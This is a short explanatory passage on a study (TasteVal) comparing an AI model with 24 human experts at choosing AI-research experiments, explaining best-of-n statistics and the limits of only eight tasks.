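### A test with eight tasks

For long, open-ended work, it may not be possible to test AI and experts on even a hundred shared cases. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models and people choose experiments in AI research. Each model or person designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, but the same coding agent ran all the experiments, so programming skill didn't affect the comparison. Across eight tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts.

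The AI was compared with the best human attempt on each task, which is an unusually high standard because the best attempt benefits from luck. If equally skilled people attempt a task, the best of three attempts will be about 0.85 standard deviations above their average, and the best of 24 about 1.95. An organisation also couldn't get this performance by hiring the experts, because different experts may have done best on different tasks and nobody would know in advance who would do best on each. The AI's lead over a typical expert is therefore probably larger than 2.3 times.

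Having only eight tasks is a more serious limit. If 2.3 is a geometric average over the tasks, its 95% interval excludes equality only if the ratio typically varies from task to task by less than a factor of about 2.7. Counting wins would show a difference at the 5% level only if one decider won all eight tasks. The two-sided p-value is 0.008 for eight wins and 0.07 for seven.

How much that imprecision matters depends on the decision. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that pace continues, an estimate too high by a factor of two is off by about three months of progress. That error would matter to a laboratory choosing between the AI and its researchers for a project starting tomorrow, but much less to one planning next year's hiring.
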